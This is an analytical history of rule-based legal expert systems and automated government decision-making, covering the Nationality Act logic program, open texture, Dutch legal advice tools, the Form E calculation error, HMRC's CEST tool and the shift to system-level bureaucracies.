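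Bench-Capon and Coenen, two researchers on legal knowledge systems, write that the work was meant primarily to demonstrate the power of logic programming. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, an assessment from 2022, classes it as a proof of concept. The project showed that a student could turn most of a complicated statute into rules in two months. Nobody on the project tested whether those rules gave the answers that the Home Office or a court would have given.

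### A program built on an expert's knowledge

Sergot and colleagues thought they could skip the hardest part of building an expert system, getting a specialist to state what he knows, because legislation was already written down. Others considered this a mistake. The legal scholar Alan Tyree found it strange that people who would never start a medical system without a physician were happy to build a legal one without a lawyer. He blamed the widespread belief that law is a simple system of rules.

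Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind instead designed their Latent Damage System of 1988 to reproduce Capper's expertise in the subject. It covered how long people have to sue over damage that stayed hidden, such as cracks in the foundations of a house. Philip Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, notes that the legislation filled only six dense pages and that Capper was a well-respected lawyer who had also been a programmer. An expert like him can add what the legislation leaves out, such as how new provisions fit with older court rulings and which facts lawyers usually need to clarify first.

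This knowledge makes the program harder to inspect. A reader can check a rule taken directly from section 1(1) against the text of that section. A rule that reflects Capper's understanding of the case law may be correct without matching any sentence in the statute, and only another specialist can judge it. If the two specialists disagree, the program still gives Capper's answer. The designer gets better legal advice but gives the adviser part of the control over what the law means.

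### The objection from open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, described a difficulty that neither a careful student nor an expert can remove. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car clearly falls under the rule, in what Hart called its core. Roller skates or a toy car lie in the penumbra, where the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule applies. Hart did not think drafters should try to eliminate the penumbra by writing ever more detailed rules, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and would end up deciding some cases without knowing what those cases involved.

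Applied to rule-based systems, the argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Legal rules use general words, and in some cases the meaning of a word does not settle whether the rule applies.
2. In such a case somebody must choose, and the choice should fall to someone with legal authority, such as an official or a judge.
3. A rule-based system can handle the case only if its designer has made the choice in advance.
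4. The system contains one reading of the word and presents the result as the answer.
5. Nobody can reliably separate such cases from the clear ones beforehand and keep them away from the system.

If all five are true, the system will sometimes present its designer's choice as the law. Ana's refusal is an example. The program could still be right about her neighbours who live on one salary. The objection also applies to fixed paper guidelines if clerks must follow them without exception, though a clerk, unlike a program, might hesitate over a strange case.

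Leith went much further. He had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems around 1981 and grown sceptical, and his examiners, one of whom favoured Prolog, required him to cover logic programming more fully. This led to his 1986 article "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming", which *The Computer Journal* published and then distanced itself from. The dispute reached *The Guardian*, where Kowalski replied the following year.

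Leith criticizes Hart as well as Prolog. Developers had been reassured by Hart's view that most law is settled and only a fringe is in doubt. Leith denies that there is a settled core that someone could find and put into a rule base. In his account, lawyers develop a position by arguing against an opponent's, and the meaning of a provision depends on the context in which they argue about it. In effect, he extends the first premise from some cases to nearly all of them.

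His evidence comes mainly from interviews with barristers that he and John Morison conducted for a book on barristers' work. One barrister said the courts had interpreted every word of the licensing statute because the businesses involved paid lawyers to contest every point. Another thought that the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge. Many thought it more important to know procedure than the substantive rules.

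These interviews show how law looks to people who deal with disputes, which reach a barrister because somebody thought them worth the money. They provide little evidence about the thousands of files that nobody contests. Leith is more convincing on a narrower point, that a provision may seem clear only because nobody has yet had a reason to argue about it. Rule 2, for example, seemed clear until Ana lost her grant under it.

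Leith also accuses the Imperial College group of misunderstanding logic, partly because logicians disagree about how well the formal "if … then" captures the ordinary phrase. This criticism is weaker. He calls the group's if-then rules counterfactuals, but a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if things had been different, and the group had admitted that it could not treat those satisfactorily.

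### Three replies

One reply is to leave the question to the user. The Nationality Act leaves phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. Sergot and colleagues wrote their program to treat such conditions as met and give a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This denies the third premise, because the designer no longer has to choose in advance. Ana's program could likewise report that she gets the grant if a loan is not income.

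Somebody then has to resolve the condition, and it matters a great deal who does. Ana would say that a loan is not income, a cautious case officer might say that it is, and the trace would record either answer as an input. If the decision is automatic, there is nobody to ask. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* gives another reason to keep a person involved: a fully automatic program could only generate arguments for interpretations its programmers anticipated.

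A second possibility is to store competing readings. Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, recalls that Sergot also wrote about treating open texture through argumentation. Ana's rule base could contain one rule that counts loans and another that excludes them, each with its reasons. The program would then produce an argument for refusing the grant and an argument for paying it. The fourth premise, that the system holds only one reading and presents its result as the answer, would no longer be true. The official could see the choice that rule 2 now hides. The program still could not make that choice without some account of what makes one argument more persuasive than another. Sergot's paper raised that question, and Bench-Capon was reviewing progress on it some 25 years later. This approach also helps only with readings that somebody has thought to include.

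The remaining reply denies the fifth premise by limiting the system to clear cases and leaving the others to people. The Nationality Act suited this approach because most questions of citizenship turn on dates, places and the status of parents, and the vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail. Bench-Capon and Visser call open texture pervasive, but say a system needs to deal with it only if it handles cases that are not entirely straightforward. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues propose a way to measure how much open texture a legal text contains, so that people can judge whether encoding the text is feasible.

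For an agency with many files, sending only the unclear cases to officials is probably the most practical answer. But the program can identify those cases only by features it records, and under rule 2 nothing distinguishes Ana's total of 1,300 from a clear case. The designer could catch her file by sending every file with a payment from a private person to an official. He would do so only after realising that such payments raise a legal question, and by then he could have written a better rule 2 instead. Limiting the system therefore works only for doubts that people already know about. To discover others, the agency needs some way to learn from the complaints of people it has refused.

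### Why funding and interest fell

Research money was plentiful in the 1980s, especially in Britain, where the government's Alvey Programme spent £200 million on computing research and industry added nearly as much. Only part of this went to legal systems, but Leith writes that the programme heavily supported the Imperial College approach. The Imperial College group applied its method to parts of the Immigration Act, rules on grants for industry and a company pension scheme. By 2000 most researchers had replaced the term "legal expert system" with the less ambitious "decision support system".

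Timmer and Rietveld describe the same disappointment in the Netherlands, where research groups at many universities disappeared, although Rotterdam's JURICAS project had reported that more than a hundred lawyers used it. They mention the cost of maintenance first. Even though the Act did not change, the Imperial College group had to keep revising its rules as it read further. A program built on an expert's knowledge also needs the expert again whenever the law changes.

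Developers' ambition was another cause. They had promised to reproduce a lawyer's analysis, but the systems worked best where rules and inputs were fairly simple, so even a useful program counted as a failure. Logic programming had also disappointed its supporters. Leith quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that its advocates had failed to persuade programmers to give up conventional languages.

Developers had also rarely studied what their intended users needed. Leith's example is CASE, a program by David Bainbridge to help magistrates with sentencing. It set out the rules in order and gave access to statutes and summaries of appeal cases, but it never got beyond the demonstration stage. Earlier research on magistrates' courts had suggested that technical law was not the hard part of magistrates' work. MYCIN also went unused on hospital wards, though it had performed well in the laboratory.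 People whom Timmer and Rietveld interviewed in 2018 described recent failures that seemed to have the same cause.

Leith suggests that his attack helped end the enthusiasm. But he was a party to the dispute, and his attack can't explain much of the decline, which also affected Dutch universities and Prolog's prospects outside law. Timmer and Rietveld rely on his article for part of their explanation, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The complaint about users still seems well founded, at least for barristers and magistrates, who seldom need a program to list the rules for them. A benefits office has different needs because it must apply the same rules to thousands of files. Gordon dates the first production systems for public administration to the late 1980s and early 1990s, just as enthusiasm in the universities was beginning to fade.

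## Rule-based systems in law firms and legal advice, 1988 to 2026

Lawyers kept building rule-based systems after many universities had lost interest, but for smaller jobs. JURICAS, the Rotterdam project, had already moved in that direction. Its researchers at Erasmus University finished a prototype in 1982 and released seven packages from 1986, each giving advice on one legal subject. Users could not change these packages, according to van der Wees's *Juricas* (1992). In 1988 an empty version, the "author's shell", went on sale, and buyers filled it with their own expertise. Two lawyers at a Dutch social security service used it to write a program that helped their office process applications from May 1991.

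The shell let buyers decide the rules. In a finished package the author had already chosen how to read the law, whereas the social security office could use its own lawyers' reading. *Knowledge Systems and Law*, by De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues, recommended the shell to legal authors as a way to pass on their own opinions. It called the result an "advice system", on the grounds that lawyers had too little empirical knowledge of their field to build a true expert system, and it left responsibility with the user. But van Noortwijk and De Mulder recalled in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology* (2022) that a package's authors had programmed every possible result in advance. A user who thought the advice wrong could ignore it but could not correct the rule for the next user.

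Lawyers who wrote their own packages also had to maintain them. The rules stayed close to the legal text and were easy to read. But van der Wees (1994), in *Maintenance of juricas legal computer advice systems*, reported that the file structure could be confusing and that packages built by legal experts had clear disadvantages as well as benefits. A package could not process cases saved in an older or newer version, so after an update an office could not simply rerun last year's cases to see whose answer had changed.

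### Contracts and questions inside organisations

From about 2005, commercial products made such systems much easier to build. HotDocs, Neota Logic, the Dutch Berkeley Bridge and others let lawyers set up questions, conditions and blocks of text without programming. Timmer and Rietveld examined how Dutch lawyers were using these systems outside the government programs that van Eck and Lokin had studied. In 2018 they found 15 interviewees through their own network. Three were academics, and the others worked for law firms, legal departments, legal service providers and a legal aid insurer. Most had designed, introduced or used a system, or worked for a company that sold such systems.

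This is a good group to ask why projects fail. But their answers cannot show how many Dutch lawyers use such software, and the group leaves out members of the public who rely on the software's advice. One of the two researchers also helped design the Utrecht systems described below, so the study is partly an account by people who build these programs.

Most of the practitioners worked on contract drafting. A salesperson who needs a non-disclosure agreement enters the names and whether both companies must keep secrets or only one, and a program assembles the text. The legal department wrote the clauses and the conditions for using them, so the salesperson supplies only facts. The department also gets a record of every agreement and no longer has to worry about colleagues using old templates. One respondent estimated the saving from automating these agreements at about 5 percent of their own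 legal department's total budget, and also reported better quality.

Another respondent's program drafted purchasing contracts and rated their risk, which determined whether a specialised lawyer should review them. This saved the department a lot of work, but a mistake in the risk rules may go unnoticed because a contract wrongly rated as safe never reaches a lawyer who could recognise the danger. The department would have to send a lawyer some of the contracts rated as safe to find out how often this happens.

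Programs can also sort legal questions before they reach a lawyer. The municipality of Utrecht chose two subjects for such programs, on which its legal department received several hundred questions a year. One program helps officials work out whether the city may subsidise something, buy it without a formal procedure, or has to hold a public tender under Dutch and European law. The other shows which officials may perform legal acts for the city, and on what conditions. Timmer and Rietveld found short questionnaires more effective for these questions than text on an internal website. The city can largely decide who may sign a contract, but a court may reject its reading of European tender law.

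Lawyers were reluctant to use these systems unless they saved time. Many worked around them, for instance by still drafting contracts in a word processor. That seems reasonable for a lawyer who already knows which clauses she wants and would have to answer ten questions to get them. But every contract she writes this way is missing from the department's records and may contain an outdated clause. Respondents also reported that some lawyers felt the programs undermined their professional autonomy. Since most respondents were on the builders' side, the lawyers who refused might have given other reasons, such as bad clauses.

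Adoption was also slow because analysing the work a program was meant to support took longer than building the program, and few legal departments could spare people for the analysis. One respondent compared his organisation to cartoon cavemen who push a cart with square wheels and say they are too busy to fit round ones.

### Advice for people without a lawyer

Several Dutch systems advise the public directly. Appjection, which law students from Leiden developed, helps drivers contest traffic fines and can estimate their chances. Flightclaim helps passengers get money back after a delay. UitElkaar guides couples through a divorce. The partners answer questions separately, and if they agree, the program produces all the documents for a fixed price that includes court fees. They can also consult a mediator.

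MagOntslag, the program on dismissal law, gives an employee or employer an assessment of their legal position. If the position is worth defending, the program produces documents for negotiations or, if necessary, court. Some of its calculations weigh combinations of answers against each other, so it goes beyond simple if-then rules. It also tries to cover situations on which no court has published a ruling. For these, the researchers who maintain it rely on their own interpretation of statutes and cases.

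Their interpretation may be excellent, but it can gain influence without a court ever confirming it. If an employer and his employee both learn from MagOntslag that a certain kind of dismissal is probably unlawful, the employer has good reason to settle. If many others do the same, the question may not come before a judge for years. Timmer and Rietveld acknowledge that a system could become dominant and hold back changes in the law. They also report, as a benefit, that the research behind MagOntslag reveals differences between judges that the cases don't justify.

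Supporters defend such tools largely by comparing them with what people would do without them. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may otherwise copy a contract from the internet, and Timmer and Rietveld think a professional tool for a small fee could well be better. González-Espejo and Metin, who both lead legal innovation organisations, add that the programs work at any hour, treat like cases alike and produce results that can be explained, because people wrote the rules. They mention a program in Amsterdam that helps residents judge whether to appeal against certain administrative decisions. Some residents would probably never consider an appeal without it.

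These arguments are sensible, but there is little evidence that users end up better off. Timmer and Rietveld knew of no legal proceedings by customers who had run into trouble with a self-help contract. But a customer may not discover a bad clause until a dispute arises, and may then blame the other party. Quality is also expensive. MagOntslag needs specialists in both labour law and software, and its team has struggled to cover that cost at a price users can afford.

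### The calculator in Form E

Consistency can work against the user, as an error in a British court form shows. People who divorce in England and Wales use Form E to disclose their finances to each other and the court. The Ministry of Justice's online version added up the figures automatically, but the formula in the summary at paragraph 2.20 failed to deduct certain liabilities. Someone with £200,000 in assets and £50,000 in such debts would appear to be worth £200,000 instead of £150,000, and might have to pay too much or receive too little.

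*Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), the courts minister's statement to Parliament, reports that the faulty formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. Court staff checked 36,527 cases with a Form E from those periods and found wrong totals in 3,638, or 10 percent. Of these, 1,403 were still running, so staff could warn the court, and 2,235 were closed. The wrong total did not necessarily affect the outcome, because the parties often dispute or update these figures later. A search of 459 cases with a related form, E1, found three with the same error, according to Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version*.

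Nicola Matheson-Durrant, an adviser with no legal qualification, found the fault. She had noticed odd totals earlier in 2015 and at first suspected her own or her clients' computers. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2015) quotes her claim that no solicitor, barrister or judge in the country had noticed. That is hard to verify, since a lawyer might have corrected a total by hand and told nobody. Kim Beatson, a family lawyer, said in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) that practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version and would always check the sums. If so, the people best able to spot the error were mostly using other software. People who relied on the official form's arithmetic often had no solicitor.

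This program was easy to inspect, since the debts and the total were on the same form and anyone with a calculator could compare them. The dates also suggest that a correct version was online between the two faulty periods, so running one example through the old and new forms would have exposed the problem, but apparently nobody had that task.

The ministry learned of the error on 10 December 2015 and replaced the form four days later without a public announcement. The minister learned of it on 16 December, and a notice appeared the next day, after the press had reported the error. The courts wrote to everyone in the closed cases and offered a free application to change or cancel the order. The ministry decided to disable the calculator while it considered the form's future. The former spouses still had to work out for themselves whether the missing debts had affected their settlement and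 whether reopening the divorce was worthwhile.

### The employment status tool

In March 2017 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, launched Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST), a tool that helps organisations apply the tax rules called IR35. Under these rules, a contractor who works through her own company is taxable much like an employee if she would have counted as one had the client hired her directly. Unlike the arithmetic in Form E, this question often has no right answer until a judge decides it. Public bodies have had to answer it for the contractors they use since 2017, and medium-sized and large companies since 2021.

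Courts look at the whole working relationship to decide whether someone is an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *Threshold Changes To UK Off-Payroll Working Rules (IR35)*, a law firm's guide, lists the main factors, including how far the client controls the work, whether the contractor could really send a substitute, whether the client must offer work and the contractor must accept it, and whether the contractor carries financial risk. No fixed number of these factors makes someone an employee.

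CEST turns the factors into questions with set answers. The user enters details such as how the client pays the contractor and who decides what she does, when and where. Each combination of answers produces one of three results: IR35 applies, it doesn't apply, or the tool cannot determine whether it applies. HMRC has published the logic in *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST)* (2020), a collection of documents that now includes the April 2025 version, so outsiders can see which answers produce which result.

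Some of the entries require legal judgment, like the "right of abode" in the nationality program. For example, a web developer's contract might allow her to send a replacement even though her client would never accept one. Asked about substitution, a user who reads only the contract will answer yes, while one who considers what actually happens will answer no, and the trace would be correct for either user. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group similarly warns in *Are you completing the CEST tool correctly?* (2025) that misunderstood questions can make the outcome unreliable.

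Critics have argued since the launch that the tool's rules misstate the law. They object mainly to how it handles mutuality of obligation, the duty of one side to provide work or pay for it and of the other to do it. HMRC believes that any contract for paid work contains this, so the tool assumes it. Dave Chaplin, who runs the contractors' website ContractorCalculator, is among those who think the law requires more.

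The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about football referees and PGMOL, the organisation that engages them for matches in England. In 2024 the court found enough mutual obligation in the contracts for individual matches, but sent the case back to a tribunal to weigh everything else. HMRC revised its staff manual after the ruling, according to Tax Adviser's *Spotlight*. The tribunal then held that the referees were self-employed, and in June 2026 HMRC gave up the case. Chaplin told Young (2026), in *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends*, that the litigation exposed flaws in CEST. The case supports him only in part, because HMRC won on the obligation that CEST assumes and lost on the overall assessment, which is the hardest part to reduce to set answers. One ruling about referees also can't show how often CEST is wrong about other workers, such as web developers.

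Figures on accuracy would help more. In 2019 ContractorCalculator claimed that HMRC had admitted doing no formal testing since CEST's release that would provide detailed evidence of its accuracy. Recruiter's *HMRC refutes ContractorCalculator claims of CEST inaccuracies* (2019) reports that HMRC expressed confidence in the tool. HM Treasury later told Parliament that developers had tested CEST rigorously, with outside help. Both ContractorCalculator's claim and the Treasury's statement could be true, since the first concerns the period after the launch and the second the period before it. To settle the matter, someone would have to enter the facts of decided cases, without letting the known result influence the answers, and count how often the tool agreed with the judge.

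About 20 percent of CEST users get no determination. One count in Taxation, a professional magazine, put these cases at 210,100, against 308,176 in which IR35 applied. Seb Maley, who heads the contractor services firm Qdos, was astonished that the government still defended such a tool. But this area of law has so much open texture that "unable to determine" may be the most honest result CEST gives. A version that always produced an answer would hide more doubtful choices. The main difficulty is that the client must still decide whether IR35 applies, and may have chosen the tool because it had no expert to ask. HMRC offers a helpline for these cases.

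HMRC disclosed in March 2024 that CEST's code had not changed since October 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *CEST*. It revised the tool in April 2025. In *Spot the Difference*, published two months later, the law firm Bird & Bird judged the changes a sensible improvement in usability and transparency. CEST was still in service in 2026, though Computer Weekly's *IR35* reports that use had fallen by 73 percent since the 2021–22 tax year. Distrust may explain some of the fall, but use was also bound to drop after the rules changed in 2021, when many companies had to classify all their contractors at once.

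### When a simplified answer becomes the law people follow

Clients don't have to use CEST, and its answers do not bind the courts, but they have a strong reason to follow them. On the tool's official page, *Check employment status for tax*, HMRC promises to stand by a result if the information is accurate and in line with its guidance. A client that decides without the tool has no such protection, and mistakes are expensive. In *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling*, Ingham (2026) reported in October that the department faced the £38.5 million liability and a possible £8.9 million penalty, after HMRC found that it had not taken reasonable care. Other clients will notice the size of the bill, whatever method the department had used.

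HMRC's promise to accept the tool's result protects the client, but it does little for a contractor whom the tool wrongly treats as an employee. She can object, and larger clients must have a procedure for handling objections. But a client that agreed with her would lose that protection, so many will prefer to deduct the tax.

Two American law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, have studied how official guidance acquires this kind of force. One of their main examples is the Interactive Tax Assistant, the US tax authority's online questionnaire. They use the word "simplexity" for guidance that presents complicated or unsettled law as clear and simple without changing the law itself. The simple version may favour the taxpayer or the government. People with a tax adviser can find out what it leaves out, but others are likely to take it as the law. American taxpayers also generally cannot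 hold the tax authority to such informal guidance, so HMRC's promise gives British users a valuable protection that American users lack.

In one respect, an error in an advice tool can be harder to correct than one in an automatic decision. Suppose Ana's municipality puts a questionnaire on its website for people to fill in before they apply for the grant. She adds up this month's payments as instructed, enters 1,300, and gets the result that she does not qualify, so she does not apply. The municipality therefore never issues a refusal that she could object to or a court could annul. Her case won't appear among its complaints either, because it has no file on her.

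The designer could add a warning that a loan may not count as income, or give a conditional answer, as the nationality program did for "good character". But each warning makes the questionnaire longer and leaves the user with a legal question she had hoped the tool would answer. Designers must therefore choose which doubts to mention, and that choice may influence more people than a court ruling on the same point.

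### Who answers for a wrong output

Professional rules can require someone to check automated documents. In 2013 the Dutch retailer HEMA and several notary firms launched an online service for standard documents such as simple wills. The notaries' professional association complained, but Timmer and Rietveld report that the highest disciplinary judge allowed the arrangement in 2015 because the notaries had sufficient control over the service and always made a final check. A customer who buys a contract from a self-help website has no professional who must check it. LegalZoom, an American provider, faced lawsuits in several states over the unauthorised practice of law, but the prevailing view now is that it does not give legal advice. That keeps the service cheap and widely available, but customers cannot expect a lawyer's duty of care.

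Language models make the final check more demanding. A notary can examine a rule base and its standard clauses once, then concentrate on whether the facts in each case fit, but a language model may produce different text for the same request, so somebody has to read every result. In 2022, with earlier learning programs in mind, Van Noortwijk and De Mulder concluded that handing legal decisions to computers was undesirable for the foreseeable future, partly because such programs could not explain and justify their results well enough.

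Firms have nevertheless begun to use language models for work that once suited an advice system. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law because the regulator saw a high risk that it would invent cases. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces. This resembles the HEMA ruling, except that solicitors may have to answer for text whose origin they cannot trace.

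Suppliers may come to share the responsibility. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed extending product liability to software and AI. Users of legal tools might gain little from this, since British product liability has mainly covered injury and damage to property, while bad legal advice usually makes people lose money or rights.

For now, the English courts hold the lawyer responsible. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had cited rulings that did not exist. The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had relied on research his client did with AI tools, and the court did not accept this as an excuse. If the client had represented himself and filed the same research, there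 would have been no one for a professional regulator to discipline.

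## How government programs moved from helping officials to deciding cases, 1972 to 2018

In a law firm, a lawyer normally stands between the program and the client. In large government agencies, officials gradually lost that role. Programs first did calculations for officials, then guided them through each case, and finally issued decisions that no official had read.

### Three generations of programs

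In *Three Generations of Computerized Systems for Public Administration*, Bing (1990) describes how these systems developed in Norway. The first generation stored data and did calculations, and was accompanied by "computer-oriented legislation", or statutes written with a computer in mind. The second moved the paper forms that structured an official's work onto the screen. The third, just emerging when Bing wrote, was meant to combine an official's tools in one workstation and add knowledge-based methods, such as a rule base.

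In Ana's municipality, a first-generation program would add up payments an official had copied from her bank statement. A second-generation program would show the official a form with a field for monthly income. A third-generation program would apply the four rules and propose a refusal. Bing thought all these programs could affect legal decisions in similar ways, depending on how much of the work they automated.

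He worried mainly that strict criteria would replace vague ones and that agencies would reuse facts they had already collected. If the grant law had promised help to "residents in need", for example, somebody would have had to replace need with a test a program could calculate, such as a monthly income under 1,200. That test is more predictable, but a resident with an income of 1,250 and high medical bills would fail it. An agency that already holds an income figure also has little reason to ask for a new one, even if another office collected the old one for a different purpose.

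Before programs decided cases, the people who wrote circular letters for the Norwegian administration had much of the power that later went to system designers. Most users of legal information in the administration were not lawyers. They worked from loose-leaf collections of statutes, regulations and circulars, and the circulars explained how to interpret the law and went through typical cases step by step. Bing reports that a lawyer with a difficult question would turn to textbooks, court rulings and foreign law, whereas an official would study the same circulars more closely. But an official had to look at a file to apply a circular to it, and might notice that the case did not fit.

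Norway also had a program for housing aid. Fremont (1994) lists it in *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights* with other expert systems of the late 1980s, including programs for school admissions in Yugoslavia, VAT audits, public procurement and Swedish social assistance. Some of these were clearly meant to support decisions, such as the VAT program, a "toolbox" for auditors, and the Swedish program, a "support system".

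Fremont, who taught law in Montreal, admitted that expert systems had produced few impressive results. He knew of three legal ones in Canada, none of which any agency or company used. But he thought agencies badly needed help. A royal commission had estimated mistaken unemployment insurance payments at $120 million in 1986, and attributed 20 percent to clerical mistakes and 15 percent to wrong decisions by agents. Those two causes account for $42 million, so a program that avoided both might have left most of the problem unsolved. Fremont suspected the real figure was much higher from the claimants' point of view.

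He wrote that a legal expert system could in theory replace the agents altogether, even in cases that depended on whether someone had left her job voluntarily. He was too optimistic in believing that the technology at least could not make administrative justice worse. An agent who misunderstands the law gets only her own files wrong, but a mistake in a program recurs in every file with the same features, as it later did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

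### Street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy

Two large Dutch agencies had gone well beyond decision support by the end of the 1990s. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, cited these agencies to argue that computers had changed who holds power inside an agency. They started from Michael Lipsky's 1980 book on street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that these employees make policy as well as carry it out, because their daily decisions are what citizens experience.

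Dutch officials once judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and set the amount. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

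The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print officials' decisions. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. For example, a standard letter requires fixed categories of outcome, those categories require a standard method of assessment, and the method determines which facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for decisions, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

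The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment rules in great detail. Staff typed students' forms into the computer, which made and printed the decisions without further input. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again, partly because students complained and employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Typists' jobs also began to disappear, as students increasingly entered their own data and links to other agencies supplied incomes from the tax authorities and personal details from municipalities.

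Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, Dutch traffic offences fell under criminal law. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could lower the amount or drop the case. Otherwise, the case might go before a judge. From 1990 these offences fell under administrative law, and cameras took over most of the observation. Police staff entered the data, and a new central collection agency automatically turned them into fines. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast, for example, was the same in all circumstances. At first the agency did not put its telephone number on the letter.

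Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three types of agency:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computers | Storing data | Assessing cases | Running the whole process and exchanging data |
| Officials' part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone complains or objects |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
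| Law | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for officials |

The student grants agency was already making automatic decisions in 1986, although Bovens and Zouridis class it as screen-level at that point. Its staff only typed in forms, and the computer issued the decisions. The computer had last served as decision support in the early 1980s, when officials still pressed the button. The agency became system-level later, when it no longer needed anyone to type.

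They limit their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. Automation is easier where a statute sets out if-then rules than where it lists interests for an official to weigh. It is also more likely in a large, centralised agency where legal experts and system designers form an alliance, backed by managers who want efficiency. Once installed, the computers add to the pressure for detailed rules, which make further automation easier.

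Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in having programs decide cases. A program that receives only a form cannot penalise a student for arriving by car or being able to sew. But they argue that discretion has moved to the designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who build the system, because these people choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide how processes connect. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of the rule on students' travel expenses, where an administrative court did not accept the interpretation that the designers had written into the program.

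### How much discretion the designers received

The claim is plausible, but the two cases support it less strongly than they first seem to. Much of the officials' discretion did not pass to the designers, because the legislature had abolished it. The 1986 Act set out in detail how student grants were to be assessed. Under the old traffic law, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a sign had been missing. The new law, Bovens and Zouridis report, did not allow such reductions, so a designer who left them out of the program was following the statute.

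The travel expenses rule is the only example Bovens and Zouridis identify of a coded interpretation that the legislature did not choose. It shows that designers interpret law, but not how often they do so or how much money depends on it.

Designers may also have influenced the statutes. If an agency tells a ministry that it can process half a million applications only under precise criteria, the ministry has a strong reason to write them. The legislature still formally makes the choice, but the system's requirements have helped shape it. Bing's "computer-oriented legislation" suggests that this began early. Bovens and Zouridis add that Dutch politicians approved the rule changes and technology spending but never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency.

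It is also unclear who inside an agency holds the new power. Kennedy (2016), in *E-Regulation and the Rule of Law*, writes that technology can shift discretion from individual decision-makers to systems analysts, developers and senior management. Senior management matters because a programmer seldom decides alone how much to spend on exceptions. If the designer of rule 2 had proposed sending every file with a private payment to an official, a manager would have asked how many officials that required.

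### Where officials still decide

Officials also keep some discretion in an automatic system when people contest its decisions. The student grants agency kept a few officials of the old kind in its objections department, and a public prosecutor still considered appeals against traffic fines. These officials can examine facts that the program did not have. But they see only the cases of people who complain, so a student who assumed that the computer must be right never reached them. Bovens and Zouridis report that appeals against fines were rare.

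Data entry also leaves room for judgment. An official who types Ana's monthly income into a form decides whether to include the 400, and the program will accept either figure. In 2010 Garry Downes, then president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, named three basic problems with using computers in government decisions. Someone may enter the wrong data, someone may enter the right data wrongly, or the programming may be incorrect. The first two can occur even when the rule base has no errors.

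Groothuis found an example in her study of general assistance decisions in a Dutch municipality. The law allowed the municipality to disregard part of the wages of parents with a child under five, which raised their benefit. The program fully supported this rule, but one applicant who qualified did not get the higher benefit, probably because the official had answered one of the program's questions wrongly.

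When applicants enter the data themselves, as Dutch students began to do, they take over this part of the decision. They know their own circumstances better than an official does, but they are less likely to know what "income" means in the statute. The program may not catch their mistakes. In three of the 200 housing assistance cases that Groothuis examined, the program did not check whether data were correct, although the law required it.

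Her two studies seem at first to favour removing the official. There was about one error for every ten housing assistance decisions, but more than eight for every ten decisions in the municipality, where officials decided with a program's help. Bovens and Zouridis, citing an earlier paper by Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, suggest that screen-level bureaucracy may be only the third-best option, because officials relied too heavily on programs that gave them incomplete support.

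But the two programs did different work, since only general assistance required officials to weigh personal circumstances. Eight of the 25 errors in the municipality occurred in tasks the program did not support, such as following certain procedures. Removing the officials would not have made the program do them. The figures are a good reason to automate calculations, but they provide little evidence about whether to automate the rest.

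### Australia's attempt to draw a line

Australian agencies faced the same question on a large scale. According to CIO Australia's *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, the welfare agency Centrelink carried out 4,402,527 reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year, or more than 17,000 each working day. In 2003 the Administrative Review Council, a body concerned with administrative law, published an issues paper, *Automated assistance in administrative decision-making*, to open discussion of how far such work could be left to expert systems. The council sent its final report to the Attorney-General in November 2004.

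*Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007) summarises the council's findings and recommendations. McMillan sat on the council because he was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about federal agencies. Agencies used, or planned to use, expert systems for tasks such as calculating welfare payments, setting tax penalties, selecting imports for inspection, ranking defence officers for promotion and evaluating commercial tenders. Ranking officers and evaluating tenders seem to call for much more judgment than calculating welfare payments.

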